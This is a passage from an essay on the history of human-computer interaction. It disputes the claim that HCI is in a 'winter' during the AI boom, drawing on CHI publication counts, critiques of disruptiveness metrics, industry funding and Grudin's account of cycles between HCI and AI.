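Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, start from Grudin's cycles and say that HCI "has been enduring a winter". They write that the impact of HCI articles is falling, that language models have taken over much of the research, and that people are frustrated with their computers. They also write that products seemingly well grounded in HCI, such as Apple's Vision Pro headset, have failed in the market while AI has grown very quickly. They propose better teaching as a remedy, based partly on their experience of writing a new HCI textbook.

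Measured by its number of papers, HCI is growing rather than in a winter. CHI published 1,703 papers in 2026, about two and a quarter times as many as in 2020. Comparing with 2022 would exaggerate the growth, because that year's total of 637 was unusually low. Kosch and colleagues report that submissions are rising, especially since language models became public. Some of the increase may be due to language models making writing quicker.

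The evidence about influence is more worrying but harder to interpret. As evidence that the impact of HCI articles is falling, Hornbæk and colleagues cite "The Sharply Decreasing Disruptiveness of HCI", a CHI 2025 paper by Chen and Li. Measures of disruptiveness usually count a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it without the older work it built on, because it seems to have replaced that work, and as a continuation if they cite both. A paper can therefore have great impact and still score low. The keystroke-level model, for instance, was very influential although it built on Newell's earlier studies of problem solving.

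Publishing rules may also affect the score. Since 2016 CHI has not counted references towards a paper's length, so authors can cite as much older work as they like. If they cite more of it, scores will tend to fall even when the research is just as original. A falling score would be evidence of an HCI winter only if it fell faster than in other fields, particularly AI.

The other signs of declining influence are weaker. To support their claim about frustration, Hornbæk and colleagues cite a 2023 study whose title calls it "still" a common experience, which suggests an old problem. A company made and priced the Vision Pro, so its poor sales are weak evidence about research in universities. Another failed product they cite, the AI Pin, was a wearable AI assistant, so its failure could as easily be blamed on AI.

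Some people who know AI well think that HCI matters more now. *HCI for AGI* (2025), an article from Google DeepMind, describes HCI as critical to making very general AI systems useful and to understanding how to reduce their harms. It sets out what HCI researchers could contribute but does not measure what AI developers have taken from them. Winograd, now retired, told The Almanac, a California newspaper, that AI is at the centre of current work on HCI.

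Hornbæk and colleagues cite the growth of industry funding for AI but give no figure for HCI. AI's sponsors have changed since Grudin's account. Companies, which were always CHI's main supporters, now pay for much of the most expensive AI research, so the two fields may compete more directly inside the same firms than they did when governments paid for AI. Hardware, by contrast, is now less of a barrier between the fields. Training a leading model costs far more than any university HCI group could spend, but anyone can use the finished model cheaply through a web page, so HCI researchers no longer need to wait years for an AI technology to reach ordinary people before they can study it.

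They have given up some independence for this access. The survey of papers on language models discussed earlier found about 150 from 2025, roughly one in eight of that year's CHI papers. The share might be one in six, since the survey seems to have missed some papers. "Rampant" may be too strong a word for a minority, but the share had grown from almost nothing in five years. Researchers who build on a commercial model also depend on a company that can change or withdraw it. In the 1980s, AI likewise drew HCI researchers to its topics and its expensive workstations. In both booms, AI seems to have affected what HCI researchers worked on more than how many of them there were.

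Hornbæk and colleagues extend the seesaw account into the future, expecting a new HCI summer when AI progress stagnates and attention moves from models to applications. They may have the order wrong, because developers are turning models into applications while the models are still improving quickly, and HCI researchers are already studying the results. Hornbæk and colleagues also make teaching proposals that do not depend on this forecast. They want students to learn lasting principles, including direct manipulation and Bainbridge's ironies of automation, and to treat HCI as an applied science whose findings remain reliable when a new model comes out. They warn against presenting HCI as merely a craft or a mindset, which continues the argument that Newell and Card had with Carroll in 1985.

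Grudin has continued to work on the subject since the release of ChatGPT. At CHI 2023 he taught a course on the history of the field, *HCI History and Today's Opportunities: What We Anticipated, What We Did Not* (Grudin, 2023). In June 2025 he, Lewis and Glassman presented "A Research Agenda for HCI and Generative AI" at a meeting in Wisconsin, according to the programme (HCIC, 2025). A title is slight evidence of his opinion, but a research agenda for generative AI fits the convergence he predicted in 2009 better than it fits a winter for HCI.
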